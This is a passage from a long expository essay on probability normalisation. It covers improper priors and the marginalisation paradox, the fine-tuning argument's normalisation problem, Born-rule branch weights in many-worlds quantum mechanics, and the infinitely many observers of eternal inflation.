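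A very wide normalised prior gives almost the same answer. With a normal prior centred on 0 and a standard deviation of 1,000, the posterior is centred on 49.99995. This suggests that the flat prior can be read as shorthand for some wide prior that nobody needs to specify. *On Bayes' theorem for improper mixtures* (2011) quotes the statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith, who took this view of a similar case and called the improper prior "merely an approximation device".

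Evidence does not always turn a prior with an infinite total into a posterior with a finite one. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a prior for an unknown success rate p with weight 1/(p(1 − p)), which grows so fast near 0 and 1 that its total is infinite. After s successes and f failures, the posterior is proportional to pˢ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ᶠ⁻¹, which has a finite total only if there is at least one success and one failure. Three successes and one failure give p², which has a total of 1/3. Multiplying it by 3 gives a normalised posterior with an average of 3/4, the success rate in the data.

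After four successes and no failures, the weight on a success rate p is p³/(1 − p), and the total weight is still infinite. The weight is about 2.0 between 0.9 and 0.99, about 2.3 between 0.99 and 0.999, and about 2.3 for each further interval formed by adding another 9 to both ends. The rates below 0.999999 have a finite total weight, while those above it have an infinite one. Anyone who read these weights as shares of a whole would therefore be certain, after four trials, that the success rate was above 0.999999. The same happens near 0 if every trial fails.

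Many statisticians therefore allow an improper prior as long as the posterior is normalised. *Improper posteriors are not improper* (Taraldsen, Tufto and Lindqvist, 2017) reports that even people who accept improper priors usually reject improper posteriors. The sure-loss argument seems to support this position, since the agent bets on its posterior and uses the prior only to compute it. An agent with Haldane's prior could wait to bet until its posterior can be normalised. If the fifth trial fails, the posterior becomes proportional to p³, which has a finite integral and gives p a mean of 4/5.

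But an agent can also agree in advance to bets that take effect only if particular data appear. Its posteriors for different data then have to be consistent with one another, so it is not enough to check that each one has a finite total.

### Two statisticians and one ratio

In 1972 the statisticians Mervyn Stone and Philip Dawid found a problem that improper priors can cause even when every posterior is normalised. They published a longer paper with James Zidek in 1973, and the problem became known as the marginalisation paradox. In *Paradox, simple inconsistency, or serious pathology?*, the three later returned to the original example, which works as follows with simple numbers.

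Suppose an uncalibrated clock times two random waits, each from an exponential distribution, in which short waits are common and long ones are rare. We want to know θ, the mean of the second wait divided by the mean of the first. θ is either 1 or 4, with a prior credence of 1/2 in each, and the second reading is twice the first.

One statistician is told only the ratio of the readings, z = 2. The clock's unknown scale cancels out of the ratio, so she needs no prior for it. The probability density of z is θ/(θ + z)², which is 1/9 if θ is 1 and 4/36 = 1/9 if θ is 4. Because the two densities are equal, her credence in each value of θ stays at 1/2.

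A colleague sees both readings and also has to allow for the clock's scale, which he describes by a rate φ with a flat prior from zero to infinity. Summing over all values of φ replaces the earlier formula by θ/(θ + z)³, apart from a factor that is the same for both values of θ. This gives 1/27 if θ is 1 and 4/216, or 1/54, if θ is 4, so his credence in θ = 1 is 2/3. Only the ratio affects his answer, so he knows that he will reach 2/3 whenever the ratio is 2, whether the readings are 3 and 6 or 30 and 60. It seems to follow that the ratio alone should justify 2/3, yet his colleague calculated 1/2 from the ratio and the same prior for θ.

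With a normalised prior for φ, the two statisticians could not disagree in this way. Some pairs of readings with a ratio of 2 would raise the credence in θ = 1 and others would lower it, and the average credence would be exactly 1/2. To show where the flat prior goes wrong, Stone and colleagues use a normalised prior for φ with density λe^(−λφ), which gets flatter as λ gets smaller. Let w be the first reading divided by λ. In the example, the credence in θ = 1 is close to 0.2 when w is tiny, is 0.57 when w is 1, and approaches 2/3 only as w grows without limit. The flat prior in effect treats w as infinite for every pair of readings. But choosing a smaller λ does not make a large w more likely, because the readings expected under that prior shrink in proportion to λ.

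The second statistician can lose money by betting on his posterior. Suppose somebody repeatedly picks θ by tossing a fair coin and generates the two waits. Each time the ratio is very close to 2, the second statistician pays $0.66 for a ticket that pays $1 if θ is 1. About half the tickets pay, so he loses about 16 cents per ticket on average, whatever the scale of the clock. Stone and colleagues offer to take bets of this kind against anyone who trusts that posterior. They now prefer the word "inconsistency" to "paradox", which they regret using because it may have encouraged people to expect that somebody would explain the conflict away.

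The statistician Dennis Lindley based a 1965 textbook on a theory that allows improper priors. He retracted this in the published discussion of the 1973 paper, writing that "impropriety must go".

### Strong inconsistency

Another of Stone's examples, which Wallstrom works through, has only one unknown. An agent takes a single reading x of a quantity θ, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. Its prior weight for θ is e^θ, which more than doubles each time θ increases by 1. Nobody would choose this prior in practice, but Wallstrom says realistic priors cause the same trouble in more complicated problems.

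Bayes' rule gives a normalised posterior centred on x + 1, so the agent's credence that θ is greater than x is 0.84 for every reading. But because the errors are symmetrical, the reading falls below θ exactly half the time, whatever θ is. The agent can work out both facts before it looks at the instrument. If it pays $0.80 after every reading for a $1 ticket on "θ is greater than x", it loses an average of 30 cents per ticket for every possible value of θ. Statisticians call this kind of conflict strong inconsistency.

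A flat prior passes the same test, since its posterior is centred on x and gives a credence of 0.5. So a prior with an infinite total does not always cause trouble. But a flat prior can, as the second statistician's flat prior for φ did. If he had used the weight 1/φ, which is also improper, he would have agreed with his colleague. A flat prior also fails in Stone's Flatland paradox of 1976. According to *On the Flatland paradox and limiting arguments*, the usual explanation is that the prior is not conglomerable, the fault that Dubins's example revealed in de Finetti's lottery.

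### Jaynes and the limits of normalised priors

Jaynes saw the marginalisation paradox as a threat to his whole approach and argued against it for decades. He maintained that an improper prior is meaningful only as the limit of a sequence of normalised priors, and that reasoning directly about infinite totals leads to mistakes. Dawid, Stone and Zidek agreed that infinity must stand for something finite. Wallstrom argues that the dispute is essentially about which kind of limit to take.

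Jaynes, following Jeffreys, held the data fixed while widening the priors. If the posteriors converged, he took their limit as the answer. Stone also required the limit to be a good approximation, on average, for the data that each normalised prior leads one to expect.

The prior e^θ shows how much these can differ. One can approximate it by normal distributions centred on n with variance n, with n increasing. When n = 10,000, the prior has a standard deviation of 100, so the agent expects a reading within a few hundred of 10,000. There the prior is almost flat from one unit to the next, and the posterior is centred close to the reading x. The posterior is centred close to x + 1 only for readings near 0, about 100 standard deviations below what the agent expects. Jaynes's limit keeps the reading fixed while n grows, so it gives x + 1. Stone's limit gives x, which removes the strong inconsistency.

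Wallstrom shows that Stone's kind of limit also removes the marginalisation paradox, but such limits rarely exist. They exist for the standard priors for an unknown position or scale, which explains why a flat prior for a voltage causes no problems. They apparently do not exist for many problems with several related unknowns. So Jaynes was right to ask for limits of normalised priors, but a strict version of his requirement justifies few of the improper priors he wanted to keep.

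He argued that the paradox arose because the two statisticians had used different prior information. Wallstrom (2003), in *The marginalization paradox does not imply inconsistency for improper priors*, finds this explanation not entirely successful and blames a step in the second statistician's reasoning. To go from "my answer depends only on the ratio" to "the ratio alone supports my answer", the second statistician has to cancel an infinite factor from the top and bottom of a fraction, which is no more legitimate than cancelling infinity in arithmetic.

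### Rényi's conditional probabilities

The theory that Lindley used and then abandoned came from the mathematician Alfréd Rényi, who in 1955 proposed axioms that start from conditional probabilities and do not require an overall total. Taraldsen and colleagues defend this theory. In it, a flat prior on the line is a family of ordinary uniform distributions, one for each interval from −n to n. For example, given that θ lies between −10 and 10, the probability that it lies between 0 and 1 is 1/20. Given that it lies between −100 and 100, the probability is 1/200. The axioms require these probabilities to be consistent, and they are, because the interval from −10 to 10 has probability 20/200 within the larger one, and 1/200 divided by 20/200 is 1/20.

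Each distribution in the family is normalised, but the prior over the whole range of θ is not. An agent with this prior can price a bet that θ is between 0 and 1 if the bet is called off whenever θ falls outside a stated finite interval. The agent cannot price the same bet without that condition.

Taraldsen and colleagues see no reason to treat posteriors more strictly than priors, since both represent the same kind of uncertainty. Suppose an agent watches for random events with an unknown rate, starts with a prior weight of 1 divided by the rate, and sees no events in the first hour. The posterior is improper, but it gives less weight than the prior to high rates and almost the same weight to low ones, so the agent has learned something. If the agent then uses this posterior as its prior for the next period and sees some events, it gets the same normalised posterior as if it had analysed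 all the data together. On this view, the weights after four successes under Haldane's prior are a sign that the agent needs more data.

They also deny that the marginalisation paradox is a contradiction. In Rényi's theory, a posterior given two readings can depend on their ratio alone and still differ from the posterior given only the ratio. The second statistician's 2/3 and the first's 1/2 are therefore each correct under their own assumptions. This makes the mathematics consistent, but the second statistician still loses 16 cents a ticket. Stone and colleagues had already answered a similar defence by pointing out that the first statistician starts from the ratio and doesn't need to derive her answer from the second's assumptions.

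### When the prior itself has to answer

Improper priors do worst when one hypothesis has an infinitely wide prior and its rival does not. *On the Jeffreys–Lindley's Paradox* (2013) calls their behaviour in some such tests unacceptable. Suppose an agent wants to know whether θ is exactly 0 or could be anything, and gets a reading of 3 with a standard deviation of 1. If the second hypothesis has a uniform prior from −10 to 10, the reading favours it by about 11 to 1. If the prior runs from −1,000 to 1,000, the same reading favours 0 by about 9 to 1. The constant in the prior no longer cancels, because it appears in only one of the hypotheses, and as the range grows the evidence for that hypothesis shrinks towards zero.

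The fine-tuning argument makes a comparison of this kind. It starts from the claim that life could not exist if certain constants of physics were slightly different. *Problems with the Argument from Fine Tuning* (Colyvan, Garfield and Priest 2005) gives the example of carbon, which would be unstable if the ratio of the electron's mass to the proton's had differed by more than a few percent. Proponents infer that the constants were very unlikely to permit life by chance, and suggest an explanation such as a designer, many universes or deeper laws. No data can make the prior's total finite here, because the argument depends on the prior probability of the life-permitting range itself.

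*Probabilities and the Fine‐Tuning Argument* (McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup 2001) challenges the inference from a narrow life-permitting range to a low probability. *Fine and Coarse Tuning, Renormalizability and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Pruss 2003) explains the objection with a hypothetical constant K, which can be any positive number. Its actual value is 12.4, and life requires it to be between 8.0 and 20.2. If K could not exceed 1,000,000, a uniform distribution would give the life-permitting range a probability of about one in 82,000. If K has no upper limit, the infinite lottery problem returns, with intervals of equal length in place of tickets.

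As the upper limit rises without bound, the probability of the life-permitting range falls to zero, but so does the probability of every other finite range. A constant that had to lie between 1.000 and 1.001 for life to exist would then be no more surprising than one that could lie anywhere between 0.001 and 10,000,000. McGrew and colleagues think that a "coarse-tuning argument" based on the wider range would be absurd and that the fine-tuning argument is no better.

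Colyvan and colleagues make the same objection and consider restricting the possible values to a finite range. If every logically possible value counts, the range is infinite. If only values consistent with physics as it stands count, the actual value is the only one and has probability 1. Any range in between has to be stipulated, and they remark that this choice would itself need fine tuning.

They also argue that a probability of zero makes Bayes' rule useless, since the rule divides by the probability of the evidence. But that divisor is zero only if every hypothesis gives the evidence a probability of zero. Suppose an agent gives a credence of one in a trillion to a designer who would certainly make life possible, and the rest to chance, which gives the evidence a probability of zero. The evidence then has a probability of one in a trillion, and Bayes' rule raises the credence in the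 designer to 1. The rule still works, but it would raise the credence in almost any rival to chance to 1, however unlikely that rival was before.

### Accepting the coarse-tuning argument

Pruss accepts the conclusion that McGrew and colleagues found absurd. He imagines learning that a bomb will explode somewhere in an infinite universe, with no place favoured over any other, and says you would have no reason to fear for the Earth. He also describes a game in which you lose $100 if the explosion is within a thousand miles of the Earth and win $1 otherwise. If you first learned that the explosion would be within 10¹⁰⁰ miles, your chance of losing would be minute, and if you learned that it would be farther away, you would be sure to win. You should play in either case, so you should also play without being told.

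The same reasoning applies to K. If K could not exceed 1,000, the life-permitting range would have a probability of about 1.2%. Raising or removing the limit can only make that range less likely. The argument holds equally for a range ten billion units wide.

It would then be rational to risk $10,000 to win $1 on K being larger than a 1 followed by 100,000 zeros. Pruss admits that few of us would take this bet. He suggests that people may be averse to risk, or may think that K has a real chance of being below that number. They should ignore this opinion if it is badly founded, but if it is well founded, some finite range has a positive probability and the objection to the fine-tuning argument fails.

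Pruss gives up countable additivity, as de Finetti did, so that a prior can treat all intervals of equal length alike and give each a probability of zero. He argues that any intuition in favour of countable additivity would also apply to uncountably many events, and so rule out the dart's uniform distribution. Under a finitely additive prior, a life-permitting set isn't always evidence for design, since its total length might be infinite. If life needed K to be no more than 0.1 above a whole number, those values would have a probability of 0.1. Pruss also rejects infinitesimal probabilities, because they do not fit with countable additivity.

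Dubins's example is a serious problem for this reply. If a rival to the flat prior gives every interval positive probability, finding K in any interval will move all the credence to the rival. The agent can therefore reject the flat prior before anyone measures K, and without considering whether life is possible.

### From unbounded values to equal credences

The objection requires both that K could have had any positive value, however large, and that an agent should therefore give equal credence to intervals of equal length. Colyvan and colleagues describe proponents as inferring the second claim from the first on the grounds that nothing explains why the constant has its actual value, so all possible values "should be considered equally likely". This is a principle about how to respond to ignorance, and it does not follow from the range being unbounded.

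Facts about the world also don't require equal credences in Pruss's example, because he stipulates that no law or random process sets K. The agent has no chances to match, unlike in a lottery it knows to be fair. It could use a prior with density 1/(1 + K)², which covers every positive number and integrates to one. This prior gives the range from 1.000 to 1.001 a probability of 0.00025, and the range from 0.001 to 10,000,000 a probability of 0.999. Fine tuning would then be surprising and coarse tuning would not, even though K has no upper limit.

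This prior is hard to justify over others. Its flatness isn't enough, because whether a prior is flat depends on how one writes the law. Pruss points out that physicists could replace K with C = e^(−K), which always lies between 0 and 1. A flat prior for C is normalised, and it gives the original life-permitting range a probability of about 0.0003. Other substitutions would make the same range cover nearly all the possible values, or nearly none. Pruss thinks some idea of which law is simpler might help, but says he does not know how to solve the problem.

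*A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems* (Pruss 2021) later recommended choosing an ordinary, countably additive probability measure that preserves "enough" regularity, where regularity means giving no possible event a probability of zero. This is feasible if the events that matter can be put in a numbered list, since weights that halve at each step can then give each event a positive probability. But keeping countable additivity means giving up the flat prior that Pruss had defended in 2003.

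Barnes, in *A Reasonable Little Question*, instead gets the probabilities from physics, which he says avoids the problem of normalisation. Colyvan and colleagues had considered a similar approach and thought it the best version of the argument, but still had doubts. If the laws made the life-permitting values very improbable, they wrote, the fact that the constants have such values might be a reason to revise the probabilities rather than look for a designer.

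Fumagalli (2025), in *The Universe's Fine‑Tuning Does Call for Explanation*, defends the argument against this and several other objections. He treats the argument's probabilities as degrees of belief supported by evidence, and denies that they must be objective facts about nature. He also thinks that physics often provides reasonable limits on the range of possible values, citing Barnes's claim that the standard models are mathematically well defined only up to the Planck scale, an extremely high energy at which physicists expect current theories to fail. This would make the range finite, but a sceptic could reply that the models may stop working before the possible values run out.

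If no limits are available, Fumagalli would use infinitesimal probabilities. These make a narrow range less probable than a wide one that contains it, although both probabilities are infinitesimal. He also notes that some proponents of the argument do not assume that all values are equally likely. He concludes that normalisation is an open problem in epistemology and probability theory. He argues that it would be wrong to reject the fine-tuning argument for this reason alone, because similar worries affect widely used methods in cosmology and statistical mechanics.

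## Branch weights in many-worlds quantum mechanics

No law or random process supplies weights for the possible values of Pruss's constant K, so anyone who wants weights has to choose a prior. Quantum mechanics does supply weights for the possible results of a measurement, and their total is finite. According to the many-worlds interpretation, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in the 1950s, all these results happen, each in its own part of reality. The weights then belong to things that exist, which makes them the best candidate for a normalised world measure.

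### Amplitudes and branches

Quantum mechanics describes a system by its quantum state, which assigns a number called an amplitude to each possible result of a measurement. Under the Born rule, the probability of a result is the square of the size of its amplitude. Suppose a device measures a particle's spin and can show either "up" or "down". If the amplitude is √(2/3) for "up" and √(1/3) for "down", the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3.

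In *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, Wallace (2026) explains why these numbers don't express ignorance of a spin that the particle already had. When a particle can reach a point on a screen through either of two slits, physicists have to add the amplitudes for the two routes before squaring to get the probability. If the amplitudes are 0.1 and −0.1, they cancel, an effect known as interference, and the particle never lands there. Each route by itself would give a probability of 0.01, so if the particle simply took one route or the other, the probability would be 0.02.

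Interference becomes negligible once a result has left traces in many surrounding particles, a process called decoherence. The quantum state then contains both a device that shows "up" with an observer who sees "up" and a device that shows "down" with an observer who sees "down". Some rival theories change the equations or add to them so that only one of these results is real. Everett kept the equations unchanged and accepted both results as real. Each occurs in its own branch, a part of reality that looks like an ordinary world and develops independently of the others. A branch's weight is the square of the size of its amplitude.

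Now suppose a second measurement in the "up" branch has two equally weighted results. Each new branch has an amplitude of √(2/3) × √(1/2) = √(1/3), and so a weight of 1/3. The three branches now have a weight of 1/3 each, so the total is still one, and the two that contain "up" still add up to 2/3. In general, the equation that governs quantum states keeps the total weight constant, and without interference a branch's weight equals the sum of the weights of the branches it divides into.

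### Counting branches instead

If all branches count equally, which may seem more natural since they are all real, the share of "up" depends on how the branches divide. In the example, "up" has one branch out of two after the first measurement and two out of three after the second. If the "down" branch then divides into 998, the share of "up" falls to 0.2%, although nothing has happened in the "up" branches.

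There is also no fact about how many branches exist. According to Wallace, a more detailed description can distinguish 10,000 branches where a coarser one distinguishes 100, and there is no reason to expect the ratios between the numbers to stay even roughly the same. The philosopher Hilary Greaves gives several reasons for this in *Understanding Deutsch’s Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* (2003). Decoherence picks out the branches only approximately, and a slightly different way of dividing up the state can greatly change how many branches contain a result without greatly changing their total weight. Branching is also often continuous, for instance when it depends on a particle's position.

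Simon Saunders revived branch counting in 2021 by proposing to divide the state into branches of equal amplitude and count those. If "up" has weight 2/3 and "down" has weight 1/3, one could divide the state into 200 "up" branches and 100 "down" branches. Not every ratio of weights is a ratio of whole numbers, so in general the count matches the Born rule exactly only in the limit of infinitely many branches, as *Local theories with parallel realities* (2025) points out. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) objects that neither the postulates of quantum mechanics nor Saunders's view of probability implies that branches of equal amplitude have equal probability. This seems right, because one could also divide each result into 150 branches, and the only reason to prefer Saunders's division is that it respects the weights.

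Other proposals change the theory so that there is something to count. In *On Hydrodynamic Formulations of Quantum Mechanics and the Problem of Sparse Ontology* (2026), a branch can contain many worlds, and the fraction of worlds that enter it agrees with the Born rule. *Unified Quantum Dynamics* (2025) modifies the dynamics so that counting universes gives the right predictions. If either proposal is correct, the world measure is a count of things that standard quantum mechanics does not contain.

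### Which part of the total is physical

Multiplying the whole quantum state by 10 changes the amplitudes in the example to about 8.2 and 5.8, and the weights to about 66.7 and 33.3. The total is now 100, but the state represents the same physical situation. *Unified Quantum Dynamics* writes the Born rule in a form that makes this clear:

probability of a result = (weight of its branch) ÷ (total weight of all the branches)

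Any common factor cancels, so the value one is a convention, just as it was for an agent's prior.

Branches can have shares of the total weight only if that total is finite, so its finiteness is more than a convention. Norton's particle with an exactly known momentum has an infinite total, but the standard theory treats such states as idealisations that no particle can really be in. The dynamics also conserve weight, so "up" has 2/3 of the total just after the measurement and still has 2/3 a year later, however often the branches have divided. If Everett was right, branch weights are therefore normalised in the world.

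### Why an agent should care about the weights

In *Against Many Worlds*, Adlam and Barandes (2026) point out that numbers can be positive and add up to one without being probabilities. The fractions of an object's mass in each of its parts are an example. If 43 of the 100 marbles in a jar are red, 43% is only a fraction until somebody draws a marble by a process that ignores colour, and Everett's universe has no process that draws a branch.

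An agent who knows the quantum state before the measurement also knows that both results will happen, so it is unclear what she could be uncertain about. She can still buy tickets that pay out within branches. If she pays $1.20 in total for a $1 ticket on "up" and another on "down", the later version of her in each branch ends up 20 cents poorer. Adlam and Barandes would object that in some freak branches the bookmaker fails to collect, so the loss is not quite certain. But the ordinary sure-loss argument also depends on people settling their bets.

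The argument therefore still requires her two prices to add up to $1, but it doesn't determine what they should be. Prices of $0.50 each are just as safe as prices that match the weights.

The choice greatly affects the evidence for quantum mechanics. Suppose a laboratory repeats the measurement 300 times. The sequences with between 180 and 220 "up" results have about 99% of the total weight. If every measurement produced exactly two branches, these sequences would make up only about 0.03% of the branches, because most sequences have close to 150 "up" results. A physicist who sees "up" 200 times has strong support for the theory if her credences follow the weights, but if she gives every branch the same credence, she has seen something extremely improbable. Without a link between weights and credences, as Greaves notes, an observer can learn little more from the theory than that anything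 is possible, since every sequence occurs in some branch.

### The argument from rational choice

In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch argued that the link between branch weights and probability follows from principles of rational choice, and Wallace later developed the argument. Wallace gives a simplified version in *Three kinds of branching universe* (2005), an unpublished paper that he warns he may no longer endorse. An agent chooses between a bet that pays $1,000 if a particle decays and one that pays $1,000 if it does not. Immediately after the payment, a device erases every record of whether the particle decayed and which bet she chose. Whichever bet she chose, she now has the money in one branch and not in the other. If the two branches have equal weight, both bets produce the same state, so she has no reason to prefer either. The erasure does not affect anything she values, so she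 should also be indifferent without it, which means that she treats the two branches as equally probable.

When "up" has weight 2/3 and "down" has weight 1/3, the two bets lead to different states, so the argument needs another step. Before anyone measures the spin, the experimenter links the particle to a second system with three possible readings, so that "up" goes with readings 1 and 2, and "down" goes with reading 3. Each reading has weight 1/3. By the argument for equal weights, the agent should give each reading a probability of 1/3, so "up" gets 2/3. Reading the second system is one way of measuring the spin. If the method of measurement doesn't matter, "up" should also get 2/3 when the device measures the particle directly.

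The crucial premise is that the method does not matter, which Wallace calls Measurement Neutrality. This premise is not trivial, because the indirect method seems to create three branches and the direct one two. Someone who wants to treat all her successors equally would therefore accept 2/3 for the indirect method but use 1/2 for the direct one. The usual reply is that the number of branches is not well defined, so she cannot follow her policy. Wallace adds that even in a universe where it was well defined, her policy would be like dating only people with a prime number of atoms in their bodies, because she would have to track every event that causes branching, including microscopic ones that never affect her.

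Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, disputes the argument's assumptions about what an agent may want. One of them, Dominance, requires her to prefer one future to another if it gives an extra reward in some branch and is otherwise the same. Price imagines leaving $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. The second will gives no child less, but many people would think it worse because it is unfair. An agent in a branching universe might likewise care about fairness among her successors, or have other preferences about the quantum state as a whole.

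Wallace had answered a similar objection from the philosopher Adam Elga, who suggested that someone might want to be a physicist in some branches and a musician in others. Wallace replied that the description of the rewards can often include such preferences. A person who tosses a coin to decide which friend gets the last piece of chocolate values "getting it fairly" more than "getting it through favouritism", and this does not violate Dominance. He regards the remaining exceptions as contrived and irrelevant to the experiments that test quantum mechanics. This may be enough to save the Born rule for ordinary bets, but it makes the rule depend partly on what the agent wants, and Price had claimed that rationality alone does not require the rule.

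### Caring in proportion to weight

Greaves thinks that an agent who knows the quantum state has nothing to be uncertain about before the measurement, because she will see both "up" and "down", in different branches. The agent needs a way to balance the interests of her successors, and Greaves interprets the weights as a measure of how much to care about each of them. This resembles the caring view that Dai preferred, except that the weights come from physics.

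In Greaves's example, an agent can sign a form before a spin measurement. If she signs, her "up" successor has to eat olives, which she hates, and her "down" successor gets chocolate. If she doesn't sign, neither successor eats. Suppose olives have a value of −1, hunger 0 and chocolate 1. With weights of 2/3 for "up" and 1/3 for "down", signing has a value of −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3, so she should refuse. If she cared about both successors equally, she would be indifferent.

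Greaves accepts that Deutsch's proof is valid but doubts Measurement Neutrality, because she sees no good justification for it without uncertainty. She would therefore accept as a basic principle that a rational agent cares about her successors in proportion to their weights. Following the philosopher David Papineau, she argues that this leaves many-worlds no worse off than other theories, since nobody has explained why ordinary objective chances should guide choices either.

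She also points out that it is hard to find a plausible alternative. If one squared the weights and rescaled them, for example, the advice would depend on how finely one chose to divide the branches. Suppose "up" has weight 2/3 and the other branch has weight 1/3. The squares are 4/9 and 1/9, which gives "up" a share of 4/5. But if the "up" branch is divided into two equal parts, there are three branches of weight 1/3, and the same rule gives "up" a share of 2/3.

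Price asks why weight should matter at all. He imagines losing his right leg to a shark. Surgeons offer to grow him a replacement, at a small risk that he will lose the other leg too, and he accepts. He then learns that they plan to clone his whole body, give him the clone's leg and leave the clone with none. He is now much less happy about the operation, and hearing that the clone will be in a branch of very low weight doesn't help. In a single world, he can largely ignore the unlucky version of himself because that person will probably never exist, but in Everett's universe the unlucky version certainly exists, whatever the weight of his branch.

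Greaves answered at a conference in 2007 that all of an agent's successors are the agent herself, so choosing between them is more like ordinary risk than like sharing goods among different people. Price replies that decision theory applies equally well to someone choosing on her deathbed what will happen to others, so it cannot matter whether the people affected are "me". Greaves also suggests that there is *less of* a low-weight successor, though he is no less real. Price does not see why that should reduce anyone's concern for that successor.

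He also rejects the comparison with ordinary chance. In his view, people use probabilities to guide decisions under uncertainty, much as they use a map to find water, so it is no mystery that probabilities guide such decisions. Greaves's account does without the uncertainty, so this explanation doesn't apply to it.

Price's own alternatives have a serious weakness. One is that every result with a weight above zero has some claim on us, without comparing those claims numerically. This avoids the problem of counting branches. But after almost any action, almost every possible result occurs in some branch, so a rule based only on which results occur would rarely favour one action over another. Price admits that his suggestions fall well short of a complete policy. He also takes seriously the possibility that there is no preferred way to make decisions in such a universe.

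### Not knowing which branch you are in

*Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (Sebens and Carroll, 2014) looks for the missing uncertainty in the short time between a measurement and anyone reading the result. An observer, Alice, may know the entire quantum state without knowing which branch she is in. Exactly one of "I am in an up branch" and "I am in a down branch" is true of each version of her, so she can have an ordinary self-locating credence.

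Their main premise, the Epistemic Separability Principle, is that changes affecting only Alice's environment should not alter her credences about the system she is asking about. Suppose two branches have equal weight. In one, a first screen shows hearts and a second shows clubs. In the other, the first shows diamonds and the second spades. An engineer could have wired the second screen so that spades went with hearts and clubs with diamonds.

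- For a question about the first screen, the second is just part of the environment. Hearts should therefore have the same credence under either wiring, so the original hearts-and-clubs branch gets the same credence as the rewired hearts-and-spades branch.
- For a question about the second screen, the first is part of the environment. Spades should also have the same credence under either wiring, so the original diamonds-and-spades branch gets the same credence as the rewired hearts-and-spades branch.

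The two original branches must then have equal credence, 1/2 each. The argument requires equal weights, since otherwise the rewiring would change the second screen's own state.

If the "up" branch has weight 2/3 and the other branch has weight 1/3, a distant event can divide "up" into two equal parts. Each of the three branches then gets a credence of 1/3. Since the distant event should not affect Alice's credence in "up", that credence must have been 2/3 all along. *The Quantum Measurement Problem* (2025), a review, notes that the derivation is strictly valid only when the ratio of the amplitudes is the square root of a fraction, and the ratio here, √2, meets that condition.

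The same premise rules out branch counting. In another of Sebens and Carroll's examples, a device measures Alice's particle, with equal weights for "up" and "down", and a second device measures Bob's particle only if the first result is "up". This produces two "up" branches with weight 1/4 each and one "down" branch with weight 1/2. If Alice counted branches, her credence in "up" would rise from 1/2 to 2/3 when Bob's device operated, although she had learned nothing and nothing had happened to her particle.

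The derivation also assumes that Alice divides as soon as anything in the universe does. The mathematics equally allows a description in which there is only one Alice until the result reaches her, and Sebens and Carroll say that Wallace favours a version of this picture. In that case, there are never two Alices wondering which branch they are in.

Adlam and Barandes object to the use of symmetry. A dartboard looks the same after a rotation, but you can use this to predict where a dart will land only if the thrower favours no side. There is no thrower among Everett's branches, so in their view the symmetry of the state gives no guidance about credences. A defender could answer that Alice's question still has a true answer that she doesn't know, and that she needs some credence in it whether or not anything selected her branch. That would justify having a credence, but its value would still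 depend on the separability principle.

Price raised a different difficulty in 2008, against earlier appeals to uncertainty. Suppose your decision affects a group of children you care about equally. If you learn that you will be reincarnated as one of them, you have no obligation to start favouring that child. Similarly, an agent who cares about all the branches need not base her decisions on which one she will find herself in. This does not refute Sebens and Carroll's claim about credences, which concerns what Alice should believe rather than what she should want, but they need a further principle to get from credences after the measurement to choices before it. Under one that Greaves describes, you should follow a strategy now if you can already work out that it will be rational later and you will learn nothing relevant in the meantime. An agent who cares only about her own experiences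 might accept this principle, but an agent with Price's wider concerns could reject the later strategy as well.

### The dispute in 2026

These approaches are still contested, according to *An Introduction to the Foundations and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2026). Adlam and Barandes argue that none of them can work, because no argument can reach a conclusion about probabilities from premises that do not mention them. Some of your successors will prosper despite breaking a proposed rule of rationality all their lives, so the natural reason to follow the rule is only that you will probably do better. That reason relies on the notion of probability that the rule was supposed to provide.

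Wallace does not address their paper directly in his 2026 chapter, but he answers this general kind of criticism. He thinks that quantum mechanics as physicists use it already implies a branching universe, and that philosophers should revise their ideas about probability to fit successful physics. He also hopes that branch weights will let us derive Lewis's Principal Principle, which ties credences to known chances, from weaker assumptions than we would need if there were only one world. But much of the success of quantum mechanics consists of observed frequencies that match the Born rule. Those frequencies support Everett's version of the theory only if observers should expect to find themselves in branches with high weight, which the critics deny.

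An agent who knows that the branch weights are 2/3 and 1/3 but gives each result a credence of 1/2 is not incoherent, because her credences add up to one. The weights also add up to one, but showing that she has made a mistake requires a further principle, such as Measurement Neutrality, proportional caring or epistemic separability. Such a principle does not follow from the weights having a finite total.

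## Infinitely many observers in an eternally inflating universe

Quantum mechanics gives Everett's branches weights with a finite total, but many models of the early universe contain infinitely many observers and give them no weights. These models are the clearest case of a world with no natural finite total, and physicists face this problem whenever they ask what an observer in such a world should expect to see.

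### How inflation produces infinitely many observers

Inflation is the theory that the early universe expanded exponentially for a period. Dorr and Arntzenius (2016), in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, call it extremely successful by normal scientific standards. But models that explain how inflation could happen typically make it eternal, meaning it stops in some regions but never everywhere. Suppose the inflating volume triples in each step, and a third of it then stops inflating and becomes ordinary space. One unit of space becomes three, of which one stops and two continue. Those two become six, of which two stop and four continue. The inflating volume doubles at every step, and so does the amount of new ordinary space.

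The regions where inflation has stopped are called pocket universes or bubbles, and ours would be one of them. According to *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (Janssen, 2026), the constants of physics could differ between bubbles if string theory or something like it is correct. One of these is the cosmological constant, which makes the expansion of space accelerate. In 1987 Steven Weinberg calculated that galaxies could not form if the cosmological constant were much larger than its natural scale divided by 10¹¹⁸. Astronomers later measured a value not far below that limit, roughly as expected if our bubble is typical of those that contain galaxies.

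To say what is typical, physicists need to know what share of observers see each value. But there are infinitely many bubbles of each kind that can support life, and many of them contain infinitely many observers. Anything with some chance of happening to an observer happens to infinitely many of them. For example, infinitely many people with exactly your memories are about to roll a 1 on a die, and infinitely many others are about to roll a different number.

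Some physicists doubt that inflation is eternal. *Breaking Eternal Inflation* (2025) argues that the usual reasoning confuses quantum uncertainty with real random fluctuations. *Addressing the so called quantum/classical "divide" in gravitational contexts* (2025) also finds no solid argument for eternal inflation. Both consider theories in which quantum states collapse spontaneously, producing real fluctuations. In such theories, whether inflation is eternal depends on the details.

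### Why the order of counting matters

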